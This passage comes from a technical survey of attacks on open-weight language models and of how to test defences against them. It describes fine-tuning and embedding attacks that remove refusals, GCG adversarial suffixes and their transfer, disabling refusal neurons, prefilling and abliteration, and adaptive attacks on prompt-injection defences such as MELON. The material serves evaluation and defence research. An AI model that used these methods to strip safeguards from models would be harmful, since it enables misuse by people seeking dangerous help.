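and then fine-tune θ* instead of θ. Once the fine-tuned copy complies with harmful requests, it doesn't matter whether the same update would have worked on the model as released. The new model doesn't even have to match the old one exactly, provided that it keeps the abilities the attacker wants.

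This makes gradient masking a weaker defence for weights than for inputs. A defence that relies on making gradients hard to use has to hold for every equivalent model the attacker can easily build. Rosati and colleagues state this as an upper limit in their October paper. If a guarantee depends only on properties that all equivalent models share, such as their outputs or the information in them, the number of steps it guarantees can't exceed the number needed for whichever equivalent model takes the fewest.

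Some defences leave this kind of attack out of their threat models. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a model in which most weights are open and a small safety-critical part is protected, for example by encryption. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true of a particular design, but it is an assumption, and the work on SpecDef shows how quickly rebuilding a model can change the resources an attack needs.

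### The value of making attacks more expensive

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Athalye and colleagues rejected this argument for image defences that only slow the attacker, writing that a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Weight-space defences can't meet that standard, because they can only make an attack take more effort.

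A defence that takes extra work to bypass could still prevent accidents, since a company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes has no reason to split layers or rescale attention matrices. SpecDef is unsuitable for this because it also blocks useful fine-tuning, but Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could raise the curvature only for particular kinds of data. Qi and colleagues think that protection against harmless fine-tuning would be real progress, provided that developers say that this is what they offer. They point to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes, such as TL-15, which means that a safe withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened.

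It might also deter unskilled attackers, but Rosati and colleagues don't expect it to stop a state. For stronger protection, they suggest research on encryption and on hardware that verifies what it is running, to try to stop attackers from rebuilding the model. A model protected this way would no longer be fully open, since its users couldn't freely inspect and change it either.

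## What transfers between models and between kinds of attack

Attackers who can't get a model's weights can develop an attack on a different model and try it on their target. If it works there too, researchers say the attack transfers. Adversarial images often transfer and adversarial prompts sometimes do, but weight edits rarely work on another model unless the two share an ancestor. If a model's weakness to one kind of attack also predicts its weakness to another, developers could use weight attacks to test models whose weights they never intend to release.

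### Why altered images fool other models

Two classifiers that only multiply and add show how much models must have in common for an attack to transfer. Suppose that they have weights w and v, and that an attacker may change the input by a total length of ε. The change that raises the first score most points along w. Applied to the second classifier, it achieves a fraction

cos θ = (w · v) / (‖w‖ · ‖v‖)

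of what a change designed for that classifier would achieve, where θ is the angle between w and v. If the two sets of weights were unrelated, the fraction would typically be about 1/√n for n inputs, or 0.3% for a small colour photograph. Transfer would then almost never happen. In practice it is common, so separately trained classifiers must be sensitive to many of the same changes.

One explanation is that the changes carry information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 pictures slightly so that a classifier gave a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the pictures to match. A dog altered to register as a cat was labelled "cat", so the new training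 set would look mislabelled to a person. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so that the features a person can see pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five types of network on altered pictures made with one classifier. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by that classifier's adversarial examples. This fits the explanation based on non-robust features, though five types is a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer and that a new classifier could not learn from. Non-robust features therefore can't account for every adversarial example.

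Other explanations concern the shape of what models learn. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that adversarial changes span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. They also found that one model's boundaries between labels lie close to another's, even in directions unrelated to any attack.

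In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for adversarial attacks. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions must overlap. For example, if three directions are spaced evenly around a circle, they are 120 degrees apart, and activating one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can make many small changes to features that seem irrelevant, and the combined side effects on other features can change the network's answer.

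An attack on one model also works on another if their features overlap in the same way, and how features overlap depends on the training data. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks from different random starting points. When the input features varied independently, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the features in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. A pattern of correlations across all the features made the arrangements nearly identical and raised the rate to 98%. In networks with enough dimensions to keep every feature separate, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial examples. Larger image classifiers also developed similar overlaps from different starting points, but the transfer rates come only from the small networks.

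These accounts are compatible because shared data could give models both the same fragile features and the same overlaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

Defences can make attacks transfer more easily. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers became sensitive to similar parts of a picture, even when their designs differed. Simple PGD attacks transferred well among these classifiers but poorly between other pairs. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended on the pair of models, especially on whether they shared a pretrained network or training data. An attack may therefore fail to transfer because the source model was unsuitable, so the failure is weak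 evidence that the target is robust.

### The mixed record of adversarial suffixes

The best-known transfer attack on language models adds a string of apparently meaningless text to the end of a harmful request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) described a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to suggest token replacements and keeps the one that makes a compliant opening such as "Sure" most likely. The researchers optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and several open models at once. They then tested their suffixes on 388 other requests, counting a request as broken if any one of several suffixes worked. They reported transfer to closed models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, though Claude 2 appeared more robust than the rest.

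In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the common view that such suffixes transfer reliably, using 13 open models. Six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model towards the answers that people or a scoring system prefer. The other seven had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Meade and colleagues built suffixes on the same groups of source models as the 2023 work and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers.

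The suffixes transferred to only some of the seven imitation-trained models. On the six preference-optimized models, the average increase was close to zero. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Two other methods of finding adversarial text gave similarly inconsistent results.

The two studies are consistent with each other. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original scoring, they got similar results on the models that both studies tested, and again found no transfer to Llama 2. They conclude that the claim of reliable transfer came from testing too narrow a range of models.

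These results are weaker evidence that preference optimization itself prevents transfer. Developers had also improved some of the six models using extensive testing by people looking for failures. The search also worked poorly on the models it was run on, which left little effect to transfer. Suffixes optimized on the larger Llama 2 raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

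Later work separates the effect of an attack's strength on transfer from the effect of the models' similarity. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models. It counted two models as similar if prompts with similar activations in one also had similar activations in the other. Strong jailbreaks sometimes transferred between dissimilar models, but every pair of very similar models had high transfer.

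A closed model may therefore be most exposed to attacks developed on its maker's open models. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (*NeuroStrike*, 2025) developed prompts on Google's open Gemma 3 and tried them on three closed Gemini models. The prompts succeeded 49% to 56% of the time, compared with about 1% for the same kinds of request made plainly. The paper's average for closed targets is higher, at 63.7%, partly because one of the five targets was the same open Gemma model used to develop the prompts.

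### Why weight edits do not carry over

Two language models can read the same prompt, but their weights have no common coordinate system. A network with two hidden units shows why:

f(x) = 2 · relu(x) + 3 · relu(−x)

Suppose a network has two hidden units, the first responding to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Swapping the units, along with their weights, leaves every output the same. If an attacker then sets the second unit's outgoing weight to zero, the original network loses its response to negative inputs, while the reordered network loses its response to positive inputs. An attack on the input, such as changing x from 1 to −1, has the same effect on both networks.

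A layer of n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings. For 4,096 units, n! has more than 13,000 digits, and each additional layer multiplies the number of orderings. Nothing makes training from a different random start produce the same ordering. Models also often differ in shape, and an edit to a matrix with 4,096 columns cannot be added to one with 5,120.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved a related result for activations. Suppose that one network computes its score as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H activations. Another network stores the same information in rotated form, as Q⁻¹ · φ(x), and reads it with the weights Qᵀ · w. The rotations cancel, so the scores are equal for every input and any altered input has the same effect on both. But adding δ to the activations changes the first score by w · δ and the second by

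w · (Q · δ)

If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, δ is as likely to lower the second network's score as to raise it. Its effect on the second network is typically only 1/√H as large as on the first, where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that ratio is 1/64, and the chance that δ keeps even a tenth of its original effect is less than one in 300 million.

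The same algebra applies to an edit ΔW of the matrix that produces the activations. The edit would have to become Q⁻¹ · ΔW to have the same effect in the rotated network, so an attacker who copies ΔW unchanged is using the wrong coordinates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but the additional differences make copying even less likely to succeed.

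The experiments agree with the proof. They used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Altered images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they were not made for. Changes to the activations worked much less well on other classifiers. They transferred best at the first layer, where the networks had had the least chance to diverge.

In a comparison of independently developed language models with activations of the same length, the average cosine similarity between two models' activations was below 0.05, so their coordinates hardly matched. Yet some pairs scored as high as 0.99 out of 1 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Models can therefore organise information in nearly the same way but store it in incompatible coordinates, which would explain why prompts can transfer when edits do not.

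The training data and procedure for a weight attack carry over to new models, but the finished edits do not. An attacker can reuse the same harmful examples on a new model, and Arditi and colleagues used one method to find a refusal direction in each of 13 models. Repeating the work takes little effort, so open-weight models get little protection from the fact that edits don't transfer. Whether edits transfer also makes no difference to most closed models, because an attacker has no way to apply them.

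### Models descended from the same base

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually moves them only a little, so all the models fine-tuned from one base keep its ordering of units. An attacker can edit the base, record the difference τ between the edited and original weights, and add τ to a descendant. If the base has weights θ and the descendant has θ′, a small edit changes the descendant's loss by about

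∇L(θ′) · τ ≈ ∇L(θ) · τ + (θ′ − θ)ᵀ · ∇²L(θ) · τ

The first term on the right is the edit's effect on the base model. The second measures how much the descendant's fine-tuning interferes with the edit, and it is small if the fine-tuning was slight or changed unrelated behaviour. A heavily fine-tuned descendant may therefore respond to the edit differently from the base model.

LoRA makes such edits easy to share because it stores each edit as two small matrices per layer, which people can distribute as a separate file. The file will load into any model whose matrices have the right shapes. It may work as intended in a relative of the original model, but in a model trained separately from scratch it is close to random noise.

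Gupta and colleagues tested similar reuse with soft prompts, which are optimised prefixes like those used in prefix-tuning. Soft prompts that made one language model answer harmful requests mostly had no effect on independently developed models. The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related models in all. Attacks on one of these models transferred consistently to the others, often with no loss of strength. Cosine similarities between the models' activations were above 0.9.

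The *NeuroStrike* experiments show that individual hidden units, or neurons, also keep their roles. Wu and colleagues identified neurons that mattered for refusals in one model, then disabled the same neurons in its variants. This affected about 0.5% of the neurons in the layers concerned. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Models | Neurons active | Neurons disabled |
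|---|---|---|
| 11 original models | 12.1% | 76.9% |
| 11 fine-tuned variants | 25.1% | 78.5% |
| 5 distilled variants | 41.5% | 84.7% |

Wu and colleagues give the last figure as 77.7%, but their five individual results average 84.7%. The variants had been fine-tuned for various uses, including medicine, programming and Japanese. A Japanese version of Gemma 2 answered none of the harmful requests before the neurons were disabled and 63.9% afterwards. On average, the fine-tuned variants ended up only 1.8 percentage points more compliant than the models they came from, so disabling neurons found in the original model worked about as well on its variants.

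The distilled models fit the rule about shared ancestry. Although they were trained on answers from a different model, DeepSeek-R1, their training began from Qwen and Llama weights, so they inherited the coordinates of those families. A student trained from random weights on the same answers would not be expected to share those coordinates. The distilled variants' high final figure is also partly due to distillation, which had already weakened their refusals before anyone disabled a neuron.

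A company that adapts an open-weight model should therefore expect its version to inherit the original's weaknesses, even if that version refuses more often in ordinary tests.

### Embedding attacks

Some attacks are neither prompts nor weight edits. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it looks up in a table. In an embedding attack, the attacker leaves the weights alone and optimises these numbers directly. The result need not correspond to any real word. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used the update

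e ← e − α · sign(∇ₑ L)

where e is the adversarial embedding, α is the step size and L is the loss on a compliant opening. This is PGD without the projection, because they set no limit on the change.

An embedding attack requires the weights, to compute the gradient, and a way to run the model on raw embeddings, which ordinary chat services do not accept. As with other attacks on the activations, the attacker must repeat the change for every request. The attack gives more freedom than a text prompt but less than a weight edit.

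In Schwinn and colleagues' main comparison, attacks designed for individual requests succeeded on every request for all five models, including two trained with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations when harmful content appears. The attacks took seconds, while searches for adversarial text took minutes. Each attack was checked at 20 points and counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer at any of them, which favours the attacker.

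They also optimised a single embedding on half of a set of harmful requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded 91.6% of the time on Llama 2 after 20 steps. Fine-tuning the same model for 50 steps reached 88.8%, which the embedding matched after 9 steps. An attacker can therefore sometimes get the effect of a weight attack without changing the weights, though the comparison used only one fine-tuning setup.

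The attack also recovered knowledge that a model was supposed to have forgotten. A version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books correctly answered 3.6% of questions about them, compared with 34.5% for the original. With an adversarial embedding, it correctly answered up to 30.9%. Not all of that recovery required an attack, since sampling 100 answers per question without one produced a correct answer for 27.8% of the questions.

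Embedding attacks are hard to convert into prompts. Replacing each optimised embedding with that of the nearest real token made the attack ineffective. But jailbreak prompts written by an attacked Llama 2 worked on 43.6% of the harmful requests. An embedding attack can therefore lead indirectly to one that an ordinary user could carry out.

### Eleven attacks on the same models

Those experiments compared a few attacks at a time. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether a model that resists one kind of attack also resists others. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight copies during each training run. Adding a published TAR model gave them 65 models. They also collected nine existing versions of the same Llama model,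 eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

The researchers used 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt: GCG, three other automated searches and one human-written prompt. The other six tampered with the model. Two of these changed the embeddings or later activations, and one set the least important 15% of the weights to zero. The remaining three were kinds of fine-tuning: LoRA on harmless text, LoRA on biology texts, and training all the weights on biology texts. Every attack had to work on questions they had not used to develop it.

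The table shows the best model from each unlearning method. The first three columns give accuracy on hazardous biology questions (random guessing would score about 25%), and the last gives a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of longer answers on ordinary subjects.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
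| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Testing with prompts alone would have made several of these methods look successful. Representation rerouting, the same technique as circuit breaking, lost only two points under the best prompt attack but 40 under the best tampering attack. TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but the model trained with it wrote very poor answers even on ordinary subjects.

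A single fine-tuning step on 64 texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The texts were biology papers without hazardous content, which again suggests that the knowledge was still there. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. The one-step result does not depend on those longer runs.

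To see how the attacks were related, Che and colleagues recorded how much each of 11 attacks raised the accuracy of each of 65 models. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that can reproduce most of a table of data. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, so three numbers per model were nearly enough to describe how it fared against all 11 attacks. They call this a low-dimensional robustness subspace and suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

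That is plausible, but the grid would probably have had few dimensions anyway. Nearly all its rows were successive checkpoints from only eight training runs, all starting from one base model. The five prompt attacks were also strongly correlated, at 0.78 to 0.97. In the smaller experiment on refusals, three patterns accounted for 96% of the variation, but nine models allow at most eight patterns.

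Some kinds of tampering helped to predict which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Success with altered embeddings, altered activations, pruning or harmless fine-tuning correlated with the success of the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack whose details were hidden from the researchers who had built the defences. Correlations with this attack were weaker, but pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted its success. Tampering attacks also improved predictions of each model's worst result under prompt attacks. For predictions based on four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation with actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, but it did not improve predictions of the average result.

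### Which way the bound runs

Fine-tuning on biology texts was a poorer predictor of which models were weakest against prompts, but it nearly always did at least as much damage. Che and colleagues took the better of their LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks and compared it with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models. The hope is therefore that

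best known prompt attack ≤ best possible prompt attack ≤ few-shot fine-tuning attack

where each term is the amount of harmful ability that the attack recovers. The first inequality always holds, because an unknown prompt may work better than any known one. The second is an observation about the models tested. If it holds, fine-tuning overestimates how vulnerable a model is to prompts and so underestimates how robust it is. The introduction to the paper states this the wrong way round in one place, where it says that fine-tuning can overestimate robustness.

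A low fine-tuning result would thus be reassuring about prompt attacks, but a high one would be little help in predicting how well they work. For example, ELM and representation rerouting did about equally badly under tampering, at 71% and 66%, but the best prompt attack recovered much more from ELM than from representation rerouting.

One version of the second inequality must be true. The best attack that combines weight edits with a chosen prompt is at least as strong as the best prompt alone, because the attacker can always leave the weights unchanged. But a few steps of fine-tuning followed by an ordinary question is only one such attack, and a clever prompt may beat it. The UK institute's attack did so on 5 of the 65 models. Among the nine models in the refusal experiment, the one exception was the model trained to comply. Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its requests over several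 turns, also generally recovered at least as much as the single-turn tampering attacks, although its success correlated with theirs.

The bound could fail for other reasons too. A prompt can supply information the model lacks, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models, while a brief round of fine-tuning may not. Results on one task may not apply to another, since recovering answers to the standard biology questions did not strongly predict how the models did on the UK institute's own biology test. Every model in the study came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so other families may behave differently.

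### Testing closed models by attacking their weights

In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on this research, Casper (2025) argued that developers of closed models, who can fine-tune them even though users cannot, should make resistance to fine-tuning attacks a central goal. He argued that leading models are highly vulnerable to fine-tuning, with the best defences at the time withstanding only dozens of training examples. He also argued that fine-tuning brings out a harmful ability, even one hidden behind an unknown trigger, at least as well as any other known method. A model that withstands fine-tuning therefore probably has no harmful ability that a prompt could reach. Casper thinks this could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

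The idea resembles designing a building to carry several times its expected load. It is appealing for language models because nobody can test every prompt. There are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

The premise about vulnerability is now somewhat out of date for hazardous knowledge. Models trained on filtered data have withstood fine-tuning on more than dozens of examples, though a well-chosen learning rate reduces their advantage. The premise still largely holds for refusals, but if nearly every model fails the test, a developer can't use the result to distinguish a closed model that prompts easily break from one that they rarely break. A developer might also give up useful abilities to resist an attack that its users can't carry out, when screening requests or monitoring accounts would reduce the actual risk more.

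The claim that fine-tuning works at least as well as other methods rests on the attacks researchers have compared so far, and it could become less true if developers start training models to pass the test. SpecDef shows how this could happen, since it makes standard fine-tuning diverge without changing the model's outputs, so every jailbreak that worked before still works. A model protected this way could pass a simple fine-tuning test without becoming any safer for the public to use. The comparison with buildings fails here because fine-tuning puts a different kind of stress on a model than a prompt does, whereas a heavier load on a building is more of the same stress.

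A model's resistance to a fine-tuning attack is useful evidence only if the developer has ruled out a failed training run. Weight attacks are a more direct test when outsiders might gain some control over the weights, by stealing them or by using the developer's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning is then the threat itself, so the developer doesn't have to assume that resistance to it carries over to prompts.

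## How to test whether a defence survives weight attacks

When a fine-tuning attack fails, either the defence worked or the tester ran the attack badly. Researchers who studied altered images often credited the defence when the attack had been run badly, and they developed rules for telling the two cases apart. Most of these rules also apply to attacks on weights, but testers have to add a few more.

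### Rules learned on image defences

The basic rule is to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that specific defence by an attacker who knows how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no new defences faced such an attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one well below the published figure, even though almost all the developers had run adaptive attacks of their own.

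Tramèr and colleagues found that some developers had tested their defence with an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one, and that others had given the attack the wrong goal. One defence used a separate detector for each label and rejected a picture if the detector for the predicted label gave it a low score. The developers' attack raised the scores of detectors it didn't need to fool, which wasted part of the small change it was allowed to make to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time, attacked only that label's detector and kept the best result. This cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

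A bug spoiled another test. The developers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another, although the two usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues read the code because of this gap and found that the developers' version of PGD left out the sign function, which made its steps tiny whenever the classifier was confident. A redesigned attack reduced accuracy to zero.

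Testers can catch some of these mistakes by running the attack for longer. If success keeps rising as they add steps, the attack hasn't reached its limit. Against the detectors, doubling the steps to 200 and starting from 10 random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so the 11% was probably close to the true figure. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended such checks in their 2019 guide.

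Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. They claimed only that the developers' tests had not shown that the defences worked, not that the ideas behind them were worthless.

### The same mistakes with language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argued that tests of language models had become worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade earlier. Many developers tried their defence only on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or ran a standard attack without adapting it to the defence. The researchers attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or other text that a model reads. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a public competition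 with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. For example, Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of those from an adaptive search.

The results for MELON, one of the twelve defences, show how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. A search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When given a full description, the search found injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

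A result also needs a comparison with an undefended model, because a low attack success rate could reflect the defence or just difficult tasks. *IH-Challenge* (2026) introduces training data meant to make models prioritise trusted instructions over untrusted ones. Paid testers, who were asked to keep refining their attacks, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against a version trained on the new data, though they made more attempts per task against the trained version.

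Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a very large computing budget to find out whether a defence works at all. Enough fine-tuning removes any safeguard, so a test of a weight-space defence has to measure how much effort the removal takes instead.

### Adapting the rules to weights

| Rule for inputs | What it becomes for weights |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows the defence | The attacker can also rebuild the model before training it |
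| Adapt the attack to the defence | Search over learning rates, schedules and random seeds as well |
| Add steps until success stops rising | Add steps and training examples, up to a stated budget |
| Report the worst case | Report the most harmful model that is still capable |
| Compare with an undefended model | Run a separate search on that model |

The search over fine-tuning settings is the largest addition. PGD on images has few settings, but fine-tuning has many, and a bad choice of any one can make an attack fail. Trying five learning rates, three schedules and five seeds in every combination already takes 75 runs. Qi and colleagues' retests of TAR and RepNoise showed that the search is worthwhile, because both defences looked strong until the retests varied the order of the examples or the warm-up.

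In attacks on pictures, a tester can add steps until the success rate levels off, because ε limits which pictures the attacker can try. Fine-tuning has no such limit. With enough text on a subject, an attacker can teach a model things it never knew, and the test then measures the attacker's data instead of the defence. A tester therefore has to choose and report a budget for the attack.

The worst case is also measured differently for weight attacks. A tester of image defences can use a different attack on each picture and count every success. Someone who alters weights usually wants one model that works on every prompt, so the tester should score each altered model on all the prompts and report the score of the most harmful one.

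Attacking an undefended model as well shows how much the defence adds. It also checks that the attack works, since an attack that fails on an ordinary chat model was probably badly run. The tester should search for the best settings on each model separately, because settings chosen for the undefended model may work poorly on the defended one and make the defence look better than it is.

### TamperBench

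Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, applied several of these rules when testing 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended.

Eight of the nine attacks used fine-tuning, and the ninth was an embedding attack. Two of the eight trained on ordinary text from books, to imitate a well-meaning user. One of these changed all the weights and the other used LoRA. Another two used the same two methods to train on harmful requests and answers, and a fifth trained on a French translation of the harmful examples. The remaining three used jailbreak-tuning, which builds a jailbreak into the training examples so that the model learns to comply with it.

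For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials, using earlier results to choose the next settings. It varied the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.001, the length of training from 16 to 1,024 steps, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. The embedding attack took seven or eight times as much compute, so the researchers ran it only with published settings.

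They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They discarded any trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its original value, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. They reported the most harmful result from the remaining trials.

Every model's worst result was above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The harmful fine-tuning attacks did about equally well, as these averages over the 21 models show:

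| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful examples, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |

The attack that presents a harmful request as serving a legitimate purpose was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models. Training on ordinary books also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. In smaller experiments, LoRA attacks brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to a score of 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93. Both scores were higher than those of the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families, so the larger models were no harder to attack.

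### What the capability limit does

When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20% instead of 10%, the harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. With no limit on the loss, the search sometimes picked a badly damaged model. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, where guessing scores about 10%. StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers, which can still be factually wrong.

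A low score doesn't always mean that a model is safe. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, and the smaller model scored lower because its answers were worse.

The limit is rough, and Hossain and colleagues accept that an attack can succeed without preserving general ability. With 560 questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance decides some borderline cases. Taking the highest of 40 noisy scores also exaggerates the result slightly. A tester can correct for this by scoring the chosen model again on new prompts, though the exaggeration is far too small to change the verdict on models that score above 0.74.

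### How the defended models did

Only two of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed any benefit. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from harmless ones, lowered harmfulness after training on ordinary books from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against malicious attacks. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader gave the TAR model 24%.

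TamperBench measures an attack's damage from the defended model's own starting point, so an attacked TAR model could pass with a score of about 16%, while an attacked ordinary model needed more than 40%. An attacker who can download both models would start from the ordinary one. A fairer test would also compare the attacked model's ability with the undefended original's, so that a defence gets no credit for damage it has already done to the model.

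Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four of the seven, including Booster and SDD, changed the average result of malicious attacks on the two chat models by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. CTRL itself may not have caused its drop in MMLU-Pro, because ordinary training on the same data did similar damage.

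To check whether the defences had failed because of badly chosen settings, they also tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. With its new settings, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer who had run only that attack would have reported nearly complete protection, but against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82.

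Even the full-strength attacks could be stronger. The search didn't vary the random seed or the warm-up, the two settings that defeated TAR in Qi and colleagues' tests, so TAR's small advantage may be overestimated. The search also used a fixed training set size of 1,350 examples. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7, but trying other optimizers didn't help.

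TamperBench also can't adapt to a new defence by itself. SpecDef, for example, would probably defeat all eight of its fine-tuning attacks, because none of them merges the altered layers first. A model that fails the benchmark is vulnerable, but one that passes still needs testing by someone who has studied how its defence works.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues argued that developers who test only against fine-tuning overlook attacks that require fewer resources. They tried abliteration and prefilling on models defended with SEAM or TAR. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can do this, and it works because safety training mainly affects those first words.

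According to the paper's summary, the attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the set of requests. However, the 8-billion-parameter TAR model answered 29% of the requests in one set, HarmBench, before any attack. Abliteration accounted for most of the increase. On the 8-billion-parameter models, prefilling alone never added more than 9 percentage points, though it raised success against a small Qwen model defended with SEAM from 1% to 34%.

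Searching for an effective edit mattered here too. The single edit that succeeded against SEAM on 84% of the AdvBench requests had been chosen because it worked on other requests, while a randomly chosen edit succeeded on only 4%. A tester who tried only one random edit would have concluded that SEAM resists abliteration.

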